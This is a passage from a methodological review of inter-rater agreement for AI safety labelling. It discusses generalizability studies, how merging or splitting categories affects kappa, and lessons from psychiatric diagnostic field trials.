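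Huang and colleagues also rewrote the rubric so that judges had to count things. The spread of scores among strong judges then fell by 85%, and the judges matched exactly in 19 of 20 cases. A weaker judge, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, barely improved. This is good evidence for explicit criteria, but the test was small and had no human raters. Wording can also do harm. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) found that minor choices, such as the prompt's phrasing or the model used, could shift results by 12 to 85 percentage points when language models labelled texts for business research.

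It matters which model wrote the responses because raters may find some chatbots harder to judge. The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study disagreed most about GPT-5 when rating boundaries, but most about Grok-4 when rating empathy. A coefficient estimated from ratings of last year's chatbot may therefore not apply to this year's.

A site could be a hospital, a contractor or a country. In field trials of DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, agreement on the same diagnosis differed between hospitals. Separating the effect of a site from the effect of its material takes planning. Homan and colleagues collected their ratings in three phases, and the largest differences in ratings were between phases. But the third phase had different conversations as well as different raters, so comparing the phases alone can't show which caused the differences.

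Reliability may also vary with the type of response. Gui (2026), in *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions*, divided essays into three groups by how unpredictable their vocabulary was. Automated scores were slightly less dependable for the most unpredictable group (0.84, against 0.88 for the least), so those essays needed more scoring systems to reach the same target dependability. A developer could calculate a separate coefficient for suicide-related responses, because a good overall figure might come mostly from easier cases.

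### What the components tell a taxonomy designer

A large rater effect means that some raters are consistently stricter than others. Raters may still agree about which responses are worse but disagree about how bad a response has to be to fail. Bayerl and Paul (2007), in *Identifying Sources of Disagreement*, recommend retraining in this case. A designer could also add an example response for each point on the scale, or an analyst could adjust for each rater's average. Splitting the category is unlikely to help, since a strict rater will probably be strict about the new labels too.

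A large rater-by-response interaction means that raters disagree about which responses are worse. One clinician may mark down any response that tells a user what to do, while another marks down any that doesn't. Their average scores could be identical, so retraining them to be more or less strict wouldn't resolve the disagreement. The designer should read the responses they differ on most and check whether the definition settles those cases. If it doesn't, adding an explicit criterion could help, but if it does, the clinicians may reject the definition itself. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), a statistical framework for human labelling, cautions that a large interaction doesn't by itself prove that raters hold different but legitimate views.

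A large residual can mean that raters are inconsistent with themselves, although researchers need repeated ratings to separate this from the interaction. Averaging more ratings reduces the residual. Bayerl and Paul note that a large residual can also mean the study left out a facet that matters. For example, some raters might have seen the whole conversation and others only the last message, and no one recorded which.

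Bayerl and Paul's example is close to the problem of detailed taxonomies. They reanalysed a study in which four teams transcribed speech sounds, using either a broad notation or a narrow one that recorded finer distinctions. Differences between teams accounted for 0.4% of the variance in agreement, while the level of detail accounted for 34%. Agreement averaged 89% with the broad notation and 64% with the narrow one. Training the teams further would have done little to improve agreement, and Bayerl and Paul advised using the broad notation where high reliability was essential. The agreement figures are raw percentages, so some of the drop may be because raters match by chance less often when they have more symbols to choose from.

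### A composite safety score for AI models

Researchers can also make the AI model the object of measurement, to check whether a test reliably separates safer models from less safe ones. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on benchmarks for bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and refusal of harmless requests. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, which are programs that wrap a model in extra steps or divide its task among several copies. The experiment produced 60,112 scored results.

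The G study treated benchmarks and scaffolds as random facets. It covered five models because Gemini 3 Pro had no usable sycophancy results. The relative coefficient for a composite score averaged over all benchmarks and scaffolds was 0.251 (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.879).

The coefficient was low mainly because the models' relative positions changed from one benchmark to another. This model-by-benchmark interaction made up about 59% of the variance. The models' universe scores had an estimated standard deviation of only about 2.6 percentage points. In a D study, Gringras projected that even with 12 benchmarks and 8 scaffolds, the coefficient would rise only to 0.51.

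The interval is wide because five models are too few to estimate precisely how much models differ. The estimate also varied widely with the analysis. It was 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, 0.37 with a different statistical method that included all six models, and 0 in the data before exclusions. Gringras concludes that deployment decisions should not be based on the composite score, but acknowledges that the data don't show its reliability to be zero.

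One could object that four benchmarks for quite different properties are not a random sample. A developer who cared only about these four could treat them as fixed, which would probably raise the coefficient. But the composite could not then be used to judge other safety properties, and people usually want an overall safety score for that purpose. A developer who averages results across the categories of a taxonomy faces the same choice.

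The G study also had no facet for the scoring method. Gringras used automated scoring throughout, and found that replacing the model judge with a keyword-based refusal detector would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. If scoring method had been a random facet, the composite might have looked even less reliable.

### Depression ratings by language models

*Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient* (Lin, 2026) applied the theory to a clinical judgement. Lin had language models read transcripts of 189 interviews and estimate each participant's answers to the PHQ-8, an eight-question depression questionnaire that the participants had filled in themselves. Each "rater" was a combination of model, prompt wording, answer format, transcript version and scoring rule. Lin created 880 raters from 11 openly available models and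 used 330 in the G study.

The choice of model explained 30.0% of the variance in scores, and stable differences between participants explained 10.5%. Another 15.8% came from the answer format affecting models' scores differently, and 8.1% from models scoring participants differently relative to one another. The absolute coefficient for a single rater was 0.11. Averaging across all 11 models, five wordings and three formats raised it only to 0.53.

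Lin's results also show why a threshold needs the absolute coefficient. Two of the models ranked participants almost equally well. Given one participant who had screened positive on the questionnaire and one who had not, each model gave the first a higher score about 80% of the time. But out of 100 people, one model would have flagged 24 for depression and the other 80.

Small changes to the instructions also had large effects. Telling models to count only symptoms that the participant explicitly reported lowered the typical share flagged by 27 percentage points. Reversing the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" rather than "not at all", typically moved the share flagged by 21 points, although the clinical question was the same.

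Much of the disagreement came from differences in strictness, which Lin could correct. Among raters that ranked participants reasonably well, two chosen at random disagreed on 40% of participants. Lin then adjusted each rater's threshold using 40 participants whose questionnaire results were known. Disagreement on the rest fell to 20%, and accuracy rose from 61% to 75%. The remaining disagreement came mostly from raters ranking people differently, which adjusting thresholds can't fix.

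The main pattern held in 86 new interviews, where model choice explained 26.2% of the variance and participants 13.0%. It may be weaker in the best current systems, since the largest model tested had about 21 billion parameters and none of the models reasoned before answering. Lin deliberately included a very broad range of settings, which could exaggerate the rater's share, but in narrower sets model choice still explained more than twice as much variance as participants did. No clinicians rated the transcripts, so the results don't show whether people would have agreed more than the models did.

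### Human safety labels

No published study appears to have estimated variance components for several facets of human safety labels and then used them to plan a labelling project. Researchers in other fields have done both with human raters. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) compared two human and seven AI raters on 120 essays by learners of Chinese. The human raters were more reliable overall, and combining them with AI raters improved reliability.

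In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three people rated emojis that language models had chosen to match sentences. Differences between annotators explained 29.1% of the random variance, and the item-by-annotator interaction explained 22.9%. Differences between models, which the benchmark was supposed to measure, made up only 0.7% of total variation. Removing one annotator could move Claude 3 Haiku from third place to first or to last.

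The nearest equivalent for safety is Homan and colleagues' study, in which 252 raters labeled 1,340 conversations where people tried to provoke a chatbot, with at least 60 ratings per conversation. Their simplest model included only the identities of the rater and the conversation, and accounted for about 59% of the variance. The rest would include interactions between rater and conversation, as well as inconsistency. But they were investigating the influence of race, gender and age, and did not calculate how many raters a project would need. *DICES Dataset* (2023), which presents safety ratings from a similarly diverse group, leaves the ideal number of raters per conversation to future work.

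A shortage of suitable data is part of the reason. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) notes that very few public datasets have both many items and each rater's scores. Jafari and colleagues have released their dataset, and all three psychiatrists scored every response, so other researchers could run a G study on it. But with only three raters, the estimate of how much psychiatrists differ would be very imprecise.

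A developer could design a G study to find out whether a more detailed taxonomy helps. It would need four versions of the instructions: broad or split categories, each with and without explicit criteria. Ten clinicians would use each version to label the same 100 responses. Each clinician should use only one version, because someone who labelled the same response twice might remember their first answer. The developer would have to assign clinicians to versions at random, so that a difference between versions was unlikely to be just a difference between the clinicians. The study would need 4,000 sets of labels, plus 800 more if everyone repeated 20 responses a few weeks later. Comparing the variance components would show whether splitting categories increased the interaction and whether explicit criteria reduced it.

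## What happens to agreement when categories are split

An analyst can see how splitting a category affects agreement by merging the raters' two narrow labels into the broad category that contains them and calculating agreement again. The raters, messages and instructions stay the same, and only the number of categories changes. Part of the change in agreement follows from arithmetic, whatever the raters were labelling.

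### Merging two categories

Merging two categories can't lower percent agreement. Raters who chose the same narrow label still match, and raters who chose one each of the two merged labels now match too.

Kappa can rise or fall, because merging also raises chance agreement. Suppose two raters sort the same 100 messages into safe, harm A and harm B:

| | Rater 2: safe | Rater 2: A | Rater 2: B | Total |
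|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: safe | 60 | 3 | 2 | 65 |
| Rater 1: A | 3 | 10 | 5 | 18 |
| Rater 1: B | 2 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| Total | 65 | 18 | 17 | 100 |

The raters agree on the 80 messages along the diagonal. Chance agreement is 0.48 (0.65² + 0.18² + 0.17²), which gives a kappa of 0.61. If the analyst merges A and B, the ten messages on which the raters confused them become agreements. Observed agreement rises to 0.90, chance agreement to about 0.55, and kappa to 0.78.

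In another set of 100 messages, merging has the opposite effect:

| | Rater 2: X | Rater 2: Y | Rater 2: Z | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: X | 45 | 0 | 2 | 47 |
| Rater 1: Y | 0 | 45 | 2 | 47 |
| Rater 1: Z | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 47 | 47 | 6 | 100 |

Here the raters agree on 92 of the 100 messages, and kappa is 0.86. They never confuse X with Y, so merging those two categories leaves observed agreement at 92%. But it raises chance agreement from 0.45 to 0.89, so kappa drops to 0.29. The original 0.86 came almost entirely from the easy distinction between X and Y. Each rater labeled six messages Z, but only two messages got that label from both.

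The second example, reversed, shows how splitting a category can raise kappa misleadingly. Suppose Z is "possible crisis" and a developer splits "no concern" into "small talk" and "requests for information". Kappa could rise from 0.29 to 0.86 even though the raters are no better at recognising a crisis.

A simple rule determines the direction. Kappa equals 1 minus observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. Merging two categories removes the confusions between them from both quantities, so kappa rises when:

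observed confusions between the two / confusions expected by chance > 1 − kappa

In the first example, the raters confused A and B on 10 messages, when chance would have produced about 6 confusions. The ratio of the two, 1.6, is far above the threshold of 0.39. In the second example, the raters never confused X and Y, when chance would have produced 44 confusions.

The same rule applies to a split, with the threshold set by the kappa from before the split. Kappa falls if the ratio of observed to chance confusions between the new labels is above that threshold. The ratio is almost always above it for a rare harm, because chance would produce hardly any confusions. Suppose two raters each flag 100 of 10,000 messages, with 50 messages flagged by both. Kappa is 0.49. If the developer then splits the label evenly in two, a single message that the raters put in different halves is enough to lower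 kappa. The fall can be small, though, and five of these confusions would lower kappa only to 0.47.

Warrens (2010), in *Cohen's kappa can always be increased and decreased by combining categories*, showed that in nearly any dataset with three or more categories, merging one pair of categories raises kappa and merging another lowers it. This is because the overall ratio of observed to expected disagreement is a weighted average of the ratios for each pair of categories. Unless all the pairs have the same ratio, at least one is above the average, and merging it raises kappa, while at least one is below, and merging it lowers kappa. Warrens (2012), in *A family of multi-rater kappas that can always be increased and decreased*, extended the result to more than two raters.

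A team that keeps trying different category mergers will find one that raises kappa, even if its definitions are poor. If it chose the merger by looking at the disagreements, it should test the shorter category list on new messages before reporting an improvement.

### Coefficients that depend on the number of categories

Percent agreement is a poor way to compare a short taxonomy with a long one. Two raters who guess evenly among two categories agree half the time, but only a quarter of the time among four. *Assessing agreement on classification tasks* concludes that raw agreement figures are not comparable when they are calculated over different numbers of categories.

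Correcting for chance doesn't always solve the problem. A coefficient called S sets chance agreement at 1 divided by the number of available categories, whether or not anyone uses them. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Nominal Scales* (2012) describes communication researcher William Scott's objection that people could increase S by adding spurious categories. In an experiment described in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, S rose from 40.2% to 64.1% when the number of categories went from two to eight, while the reliability it was supposed to estimate hardly changed.

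AC1 has the same weakness. Its estimate of chance agreement includes a division by the number of categories minus one, so adding categories makes the correction for chance smaller. In the first example after merging, where the raters agreed on 90 messages, kappa is 0.78 and AC1 is 0.82. If the developer adds six labels that nobody uses, kappa stays at 0.78 but AC1 rises to 0.89. A developer who reports AC1 before and after lengthening a taxonomy could therefore show an improvement even if no judgements changed.

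*Inter-Coder Agreement for Nominal Scales* proposes a measure, β, that in its model stays the same when someone merges categories or adds empty ones. The model assumes that each coder recognises the right category with probability β and otherwise guesses. Because β is the same for all categories, the model can't represent raters who can tell harm from safety but can't tell harm A from harm B. When raters find some pairs of categories much harder to separate than others, the β estimated from their labels changes when categories are merged. If coders guess each category as often as it occurs, β equals the square root of kappa, so in the first example the estimate rises from 0.78 to 0.88 after the merger.

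Reporting agreement for each label is more informative than reporting only an overall kappa, and Warrens (2014) recommends it when there are three or more categories. In the first example, kappa is 0.78 for safe against everything else, 0.46 for A and 0.50 for B. The overall kappa of 0.61 is a weighted average of these and doesn't describe any of them well.

### Diagnostic codes at several levels

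Medicine has long measured agreement at several levels of detail, because its codes are nested. In ICD-10, the tenth revision of the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases, codes beginning with F3 are mood disorders, F32 is a depressive episode, and F32.1 is a moderate depressive episode. A clinician who writes F32.1 has also chosen F32 and F3, so researchers can measure agreement at each level by shortening the codes and counting the matches again.

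Two raters coded problems that 209 general practitioners had recorded in 8,877 patients. For long-term problems, average kappa was 0.685 by chapter, a very broad level at which all mental disorders form one category. It fell to 0.428 for three-character codes and 0.199 for four-character codes. For new problems, it fell from 0.675 to 0.384 and 0.166. The averages seem to be taken over individual codes. If so, rarely used codes could count as much as common ones and lower the figures for the narrower levels.

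Agreement fell less steeply when clinicians assessed psychiatric patients themselves. *The ICD-10 clinical field trial for mental and behavioral disorders* (1994) had two or more clinicians evaluate each patient independently. In Canada and the United States, 96 clinicians assessed 491 patients, and elsewhere 472 clinicians assessed 1,969. The trial's kappas summarise agreement over all the diagnoses, so rare codes probably had less influence on them.

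| ICD-10 field trial | Two characters | Three characters | Four characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada and United States | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Elsewhere | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.62 |

Agreement fell by 0.08 to 0.13 with each added character. The gap between the two regions was nearly as large, at 0.07 to 0.10. Clinicians could list up to six diagnoses per patient, and those in North America listed 2.1 on average, compared with 1.7 elsewhere. The trial's report attributes much of the regional gap to this difference in the number of diagnoses listed. The number of labels a rater may apply to one case can therefore affect agreement about as much as an added level of detail.

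Splitting diagnostic categories reduced agreement more in ICD-9 than in ICD-10. When 33 raters from nine child psychiatry clinics diagnosed the same 29 written cases using ICD-10, they agreed 61.0% of the time on three-character codes and 50.3% on four-character codes, which subdivide those categories. The corresponding figures for ICD-9 were 66.5% and 47.3%, so agreement fell by 19 percentage points in ICD-9 and 11 in ICD-10. Agreement was highest for disorders with a single main symptom and lowest for depressive disorders and for mixed disorders of conduct and emotions.

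For Safe-Psych, the test built from hospital notes, Presacan and colleagues found that their two psychiatrists agreed on 89.5% of cases by diagnostic group, 81.0% by three-character category and 79.9% by full code. Moving from category to full code lowered agreement by only 1.1 percentage points. These figures cover only notes that both psychiatrists considered sufficient for a diagnosis, so they leave out many of the harder cases.

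Dividing the rate of agreement on the full code by the rate of agreement on the category shows how often psychiatrists who agreed on the category also agreed on the code. This figure is about 99% for the Safe-Psych psychiatrists and about 82% in the child psychiatry cases. The content of the notes may explain some of the difference. In codes such as F32.1, the last digit records severity, and the hospital notes typically included scores from psychological tests that help to establish severity, so a psychiatrist could get much of the answer directly from the notes. If that is the reason, splitting a category reduces agreement only slightly when the text already contains the information that separates the new labels.

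When categories are split, percent agreement exaggerates the loss of reliability because chance agreement falls too. In *The use of diagnostic coding in chiropractic practice*, agreement on 167 diagnoses fell from 52% with a standard set of codes to 35% with a more specific one, while chance agreement fell from 17% to 6%. Kappa, which corrects for chance, fell from 0.4 to 0.3, but the confidence intervals overlap so much that the true difference could be larger or close to zero.

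A narrow label can be more reliable than a broad one. Misset, Nakache and colleagues (2008), in *Reliability of diagnostic coding in intensive care patients*, had two outside physicians recode 100 medical records. Kappa was 0.82 for the full code "coma, unspecified" and only 0.55 for the broad category of shock, which covers several full codes. Because coma and shock are different conditions, the comparison doesn't show how splitting a category affects agreement. It does show that the condition can matter more than the length of its code, since a coma is easy to recognize.

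*Developing and testing a framework for coding general practitioners' free-text diagnoses* reports the best results with a long list. Two raters applied 105 codes, and kappa was at least 0.81 for 69 of them and between 0.61 and 0.81 for another 28. Agreement was high partly because the doctors had already made the diagnoses, so the raters were sorting written phrases rather than judging patients. It also helped that the framework combined some codes that ICD-10 keeps apart. For example, it put a single depressive episode and recurrent depression under one code, which had a kappa of 0.96. A long list can be reliable if its designers are free to leave out distinctions that raters struggle to apply consistently.

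Most safety labelling is more like diagnosis than sorting phrases. Few users say they have become emotionally dependent on a chatbot, for example, so raters have to infer the dependence before they can label it.

### Feelings, anxiety and harm

The clearest measurement on ordinary language comes from *WordNet-feelings* (Siddharthan, Cherbuin and colleagues, 2018), in which six annotators labeled 317 dictionary senses of 100 words as one of nine kinds of feeling or as "not a feeling". They agreed 71.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.494. Merging the nine kinds into one raised agreement to 82.8% and kappa to 0.624.

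The merged figure doesn't show how hard the nine-way choice was, because most of the agreement at both levels came from senses that two annotators both called "not a feeling". When two annotators both saw a feeling, they chose the same kind only about 58% of the time, an estimate based on how often the annotators used each label. Guessing in proportion to how common each kind was would have produced about 17% agreement.

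The six annotators, who were also the researchers, had already worked hard to make the categories distinct. They had labelled practice words in rounds, examined their disagreements and revised the list each time. For words such as "excitement", they found it hard to tell arousal, anticipation and pleasure apart, so they merged arousal with actions into a category called "actions and prospects". They also added a category for anger because it fitted badly into the existing ones. They stopped when they thought further changes to the definitions would not resolve the remaining disagreements. Even then, one annotator used "other" 38 times, while two others used it four times each.

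*Beyond the Keyword* (Ibrahim, Bessghaier and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which merging two labels barely improved agreement. Two native speakers of Arabic labelled 1,000 social media posts containing a word for anxiety or worry. They had six labels, including personal anxiety, sociopolitical anxiety, humour, and a residual label for everything else. They agreed on 51.1% of posts, and kappa was 0.378. They most often confused sociopolitical anxiety with the residual label, on 93 posts. Merging those two labels raised kappa only to 0.403.

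Merging that pair turned nearly a fifth of all disagreements into agreements and raised percent agreement to 60.4%. But both labels were common, so chance agreement also rose, from 21% to 34%, which offset most of the gain. Personal anxiety and the residual label were the next most confused pair, with 89 posts. Merging those instead would have raised percent agreement almost as much, to 60.0%, but the published counts imply that kappa would have fallen slightly, to 0.376.

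Ibrahim and colleagues also calculated kappa without the residual label and got 0.514. This calculation keeps only the 513 posts that neither annotator labeled residual, so it leaves out 298 disagreements in which exactly one annotator used that label. The researchers present these variants as a way to locate disagreement, not as estimates of how a revised scheme would perform.

The instructions caused at least part of the problem. The rules for the residual label mentioned news reports, while sociopolitical anxiety covered concern about political events, so a news report about political worries could fit either. When two of the researchers reviewed the 511 posts on which the annotators had agreed, they changed 120 labels. For 57 of these, they moved the post from the residual label to sociopolitical anxiety under the rule for news reports. Merging the two labels would have hidden the overlap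 without correcting it, and a developer who needed to know which posts were political would have lost that information.

### Toxicity and safety datasets

Examples of low agreement on narrow harm categories are easy to find, but it is harder to tell how much of the disagreement comes from splitting the categories. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) asked 17,280 people to rate online comments for toxicity, with five people per comment. Anyone who found a comment at least slightly toxic also ticked the reasons: insult, identity attack, profanity, threat or sexual harassment. The median kappa for these reasons was 0.10, and the best group of five reached 0.57. All five people gave identical reasons for only 0.4% of the comments they all found toxic.

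Kumar and colleagues conclude that people agree more readily that a comment is toxic than on why it is toxic. That is plausible, but they measured how much the ratings of each comment varied and published no kappa for the toxicity ratings, so there is no equivalent figure for the broad category to compare with the 0.10. All five people gave the same toxicity rating for only 15% of comments, although the researchers had deliberately chosen more comments of the kind that divided people in a pilot.

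The format made agreement even harder, because people could tick several reasons and matched only if they ticked the same set. If two people agreed on each of the five boxes 80% of the time, independently of the other boxes, they would tick identical sets only about a third of the time. Measuring agreement on each box separately would have given a much higher figure. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* extends Fleiss' kappa to tasks with several labels per item and to nested categories, which would suit a taxonomy in which raters choose a broad harm and then its subtypes.

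*HarmPot* (2024) describes a taxonomy for judging whether social media posts in India could lead to violence. In a first trial with about 500 posts and three annotators per post, chance-corrected agreement was 0.25. The team then merged race, ethnicity and nationality into one category, "descent", and agreement in the next trial was 0.53.

The merger may not explain the improvement in agreement, because the team made other changes at the same time. It rewrote the guidelines for clarity and added several categories describing the grammar of a post, so parts of the taxonomy became longer. The agreement figures also concern the magnitude of potential harm, which annotators scored from 0 to 3, while the merged categories described whom a post was about. Merging them might have helped indirectly, because annotators scored harm in connection with the identities they had marked, but clearer guidelines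 and a round of practice are at least as likely to be responsible.

Some safety datasets don't ask raters to choose a narrow category. For *SalamahBench*, Abdelnasser and colleagues mapped the labels of older datasets onto a standard list of hazards. A human validator then saw each harmful prompt with its assigned category and checked whether the category fitted. If the validator rejected the category, the prompt went into a group called "Others".

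This is a reasonable way to clean a dataset, but the acceptance rate would not measure agreement between raters. For example, a prompt might ask for an embarrassing story about a named person's medical history. One validator may accept the label "privacy" and another may accept "defamation". Both labels are defensible, but the validators might have chosen different ones if none had been suggested. The project's kappa for response safety doesn't measure agreement on the hazard categories either.

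*SalamahBench* also makes fine distinctions in stages. Its automated judges first assigned prompts to a broad sexual category, then used a second set of instructions to distinguish sexual content from sex-related crimes and child sexual exploitation. The annotation screen for *WordNet-feelings* similarly included a reminder to decide whether a word was a feeling before choosing which kind. Staging lets a rater concentrate on one boundary at a time, but neither project tested whether it improves agreement.

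### Rating sentences instead of whole answers

A developer can also make labelling more detailed by asking about smaller pieces of text. Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *CQA-EVAL*, tested this with six physicians and 300 answers that doctors or language models had written to patients' questions. The physicians rated whether each answer was correct, whether it was relevant, and whether it communicated risks. For half the answers they rated the whole text, and for the other half up to six sentences separately. They used the same rating options for both.

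Raters agreed more about correctness when they judged single sentences (0.90) than whole answers (0.74), but less about relevance (0.32 for sentences and 0.71 for whole answers). The researchers suggest that a rater can check a factual claim on its own but needs the rest of the answer to judge whether a sentence is relevant. Missing warnings are also difficult to label by sentence, because no single sentence contains the omission.

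They also combined the sentence ratings into one verdict per answer, counting an answer as incorrect if any rated sentence in it was incorrect. Agreement on correctness was still high, at 0.88, so the advantage didn't depend on counting many easy sentences as separate items.

Bologna and colleagues measured physicians' agreement with Randolph's kappa, which sets chance agreement in the same way as S. For communicating risks, kappa was 0.43 when sentences had three possible ratings and 0.27 when the combined verdict had two. These values correspond to percent agreement of about 62% and 64%, so kappa fell because chance agreement rose from a third to a half. The researchers decline to conclude that rating sentences helps with risks, since the result depends on how they combine the ratings.

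Rating an answer sentence by sentence took about 460 seconds, compared with 239 for rating it as a whole, although rating only three sentences gave similar results to rating six. For safety labels, the study suggests having people rate single messages when the evidence is in one place, such as instructions for self-harm. Emotional dependence usually develops over many messages, so rating them one at a time could lower agreement, as rating single sentences did for relevance.

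### Isolating the effect of a split

Of these designs, merging labels after annotation comes closest to isolating the effect of splitting a category. *WordNet-feelings*, the work on Arabic posts and the studies that shortened ICD-10 codes all used it. It avoids the guideline changes that confound the *HarmPot* comparison and the task changes that complicate *CQA-EVAL* and *SalamahBench*.

The rarity of a category still affects kappa. To remove that effect, an analyst can look only at messages that both raters placed in the broad category. In the first example there are 30 of these, and the raters chose the same harm for 20. If they had guessed, they would have agreed on half, so kappa for telling A from B is 0.33. This is what a taxonomy designer wants to know about the split, and the large number of safe messages doesn't affect it.

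Merging labels afterwards also can't show what raters would have done with the short list, because they all used the long one. Ten specific descriptions of harm might prompt a rater to notice something that a single general label would not, or might tire the rater into choosing "none". Either effect would change the broad judgement itself, and the change would remain in the merged labels.

Only separate groups of raters can settle this. *Using 4+ to grade near-normal muscle strength does not improve agreement* compared two groups using a scale that doctors use to grade muscle strength. One group used the standard grades, and the other had an extra grade for strength just below normal. The extra grade did not improve percent agreement, and ratings were more spread out. Kappa was 0.05 for the standard scale and 0.14 for the longer one. Both values are too low to support much of a conclusion,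 and the raters had only five cases to grade. A stronger test would randomly assign clinicians to broad or split categories, as in the G study outlined earlier, ideally with several hundred messages.

If one message in ten thousand shows possible psychosis or mania, as OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT, a random sample would need about 300,000 messages to contain 30 such cases. Developers therefore have to select likely cases. They can use the selected messages to test whether clinicians can tell psychosis from mania, but the overall kappa won't apply to ordinary traffic, where both are far rarer.

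## What psychiatry learned from making diagnostic criteria explicit

Psychiatrists have spent half a century rewriting definitions so that clinicians would agree more often. They began because a diagnosis could depend on who made it. *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* (Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues, 2026) describes the US–UK Diagnostic Project, a comparison from around 1970. American psychiatrists in the project diagnosed schizophrenia far more often than their British colleagues, who were more likely to diagnose mood disorders.

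### From descriptions to criteria

The Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM) is the American Psychiatric Association's list of diagnoses. Its first two editions described each disorder in a short passage, and psychiatrists judged whether a patient resembled the description. *DSM-III field trials* (Spitzer et al., 1979) describes diagnostic agreement under those editions as usually "only fair or poor".

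The third edition, DSM-III (1980), gave disorders explicit criteria. For major depression, the current criteria require at least five of nine listed symptoms within the same two weeks, including low mood or loss of interest. Clinicians still judge whether a patient's tiredness counts as a symptom, but they no longer decide how many symptoms are enough.

Researchers had already tried criteria of this kind in the 1970s, with mixed results. In a 1977 study listed in Boberg and colleagues' table of older findings, kappa was 0.82 for mania but only 0.58 for schizophrenia and 0.55 for depression.

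Criteria address only one of two reasons why clinicians disagree. Clinicians may apply different standards to the same facts, which researchers call criterion variance, or they may have different facts, which is called information variance. If one psychiatrist learns that a patient has barely slept for a week and another never asks about sleep, criteria won't resolve their disagreement. The usual remedy is a structured interview, in which every clinician asks the same questions.

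The first phase of the DSM-III trials covered 281 adults. When two clinicians interviewed the same patient separately, overall kappa was 0.66 for the main clinical disorders and 0.54 for personality and developmental disorders. Spitzer and colleagues concluded that reliability was generally higher than before and suggested possible reasons: changes to the classification, the separation of personality disorders from other diagnoses, more systematic descriptions, and the diagnostic criteria. Since DSM-III introduced all four together, the trials couldn't show how much the criteria had contributed.

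DSM-III also ranked diagnoses strictly, which probably helped clinicians agree. A higher-ranked disorder, such as schizophrenia or major depression, overrode a lower-ranked one, such as generalized anxiety disorder. Two clinicians who both recognised depression therefore couldn't disagree about whether to add an anxiety diagnosis. Later editions dropped many of these rules after a large survey showed that the rules discarded useful clinical information.

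### Two versions of ICD-10

The World Health Organization came closer to testing criteria separately, because it wrote more than one version of the mental health chapter of ICD-10. One version had clinical descriptions and guidelines that left more to the clinician's judgement. Another, for researchers, had stricter operational criteria.

*The ICD-10 clinical field trial for mental and behavioral disorders* reported kappas from 0.52 to 0.83 for the looser clinical descriptions, depending on the region and the length of the code. For the research version, 942 clinicians and researchers in 32 countries carried out 11,491 assessments. *Progress toward achieving a common language in psychiatry, II* (1995) reported that agreement was high for most categories and higher than with the clinical descriptions. Agreement was lower for some short-lived psychotic disorders and milder mood disorders, whose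 criteria clinicians also found somewhat difficult to use.

This comparison is decent evidence that explicit criteria help, because the two versions covered largely the same disorders. But the World Health Organization tested them in separate trials and did not randomly assign clinicians to versions. Clinicians who volunteer to test research criteria may be unusually willing to follow them.

*The ICD-10 clinical field trial for mental and behavioral disorders* describes the looser ICD-10 guidelines as similar in reliability to DSM-III, even though DSM-III had explicit criteria. Some of the improvement in reliability over DSM-II may therefore have come from describing disorders systematically, which a written guideline can do without a checklist.

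Clinicians may also reach much the same diagnosis with or without criteria. In *Intra-rater Kappa Accuracy of Prototype and ICD-10 Operational Criteria-Based Diagnoses*, three trainee psychiatrists reviewed their diagnoses of 146 patients, this time applying the ICD-10 criteria. Kappa between the original and revised diagnoses was 0.77 overall, ranging from 0.58 for personality disorders to 0.91 for schizophrenia and related disorders. The study concludes that disagreement between interviewers probably has more to do with how they gather information than with whether they apply criteria. That goes further than the data allow, since only three of 30 trainees took part and each was checking their own earlier opinion, which people tend to confirm.

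The World Health Organization has since replaced ICD-10 with ICD-11. Maj, Fiorillo and Luciano (2018), in *The ICD-11 developmental field study of reliability of diagnoses*, report better agreement with ICD-11 than with the equivalent ICD-10 guidelines. However, *A critique of International Classification of Diseases 11th Revision criteria* points out that both clinicians in the ICD-11 reliability studies attended the same interview. They heard the same answers, which removes most information variance.

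### The DSM-5 field trials

The American Psychiatric Association designed its trials of DSM-5 to resemble ordinary practice. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part I* (Clarke et al., 2013) describes the method. At seven sites for adults and four for children, 279 clinicians interviewed 2,246 patients. The clinicians had only the training that any clinician could get once the manual was published.

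More than 86% of the patients had two interviews with different clinicians, four hours to two weeks apart. The gap was meant to be long enough for the two diagnoses to be independent but short enough that few patients would recover or develop something new. Researchers assigned the clinicians at random and didn't tell them about earlier diagnoses. The clinicians interviewed patients in their usual way, then filled in a computerised checklist of the criteria. Patients with several disorders or unclear symptoms took part, although earlier trials had often excluded them.

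Rare disorders posed the same sampling problem that rare harms pose for AI developers. Clarke and colleagues calculated that estimating kappa precisely for a disorder that affects 5% of patients would require about 28 cases, and so a random sample of 560 people at a single site. They used stratified sampling instead. Staff screened consecutive patients and sorted them into groups by existing diagnosis or symptoms, plus one for everyone else. Anyone who fitted several groups went into the rarest. The researchers sampled from each group, then weighted the results to match the clinic's mix of patients.

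A developer could use the same weighting to estimate kappa for ordinary traffic from a selected set of messages, as long as the set included some that looked harmless. This method would work less well for very rare harms. If 99.9% of traffic looks harmless and the sample contains 500 such messages, each one represents many others, so a single disagreement could change the result considerably.

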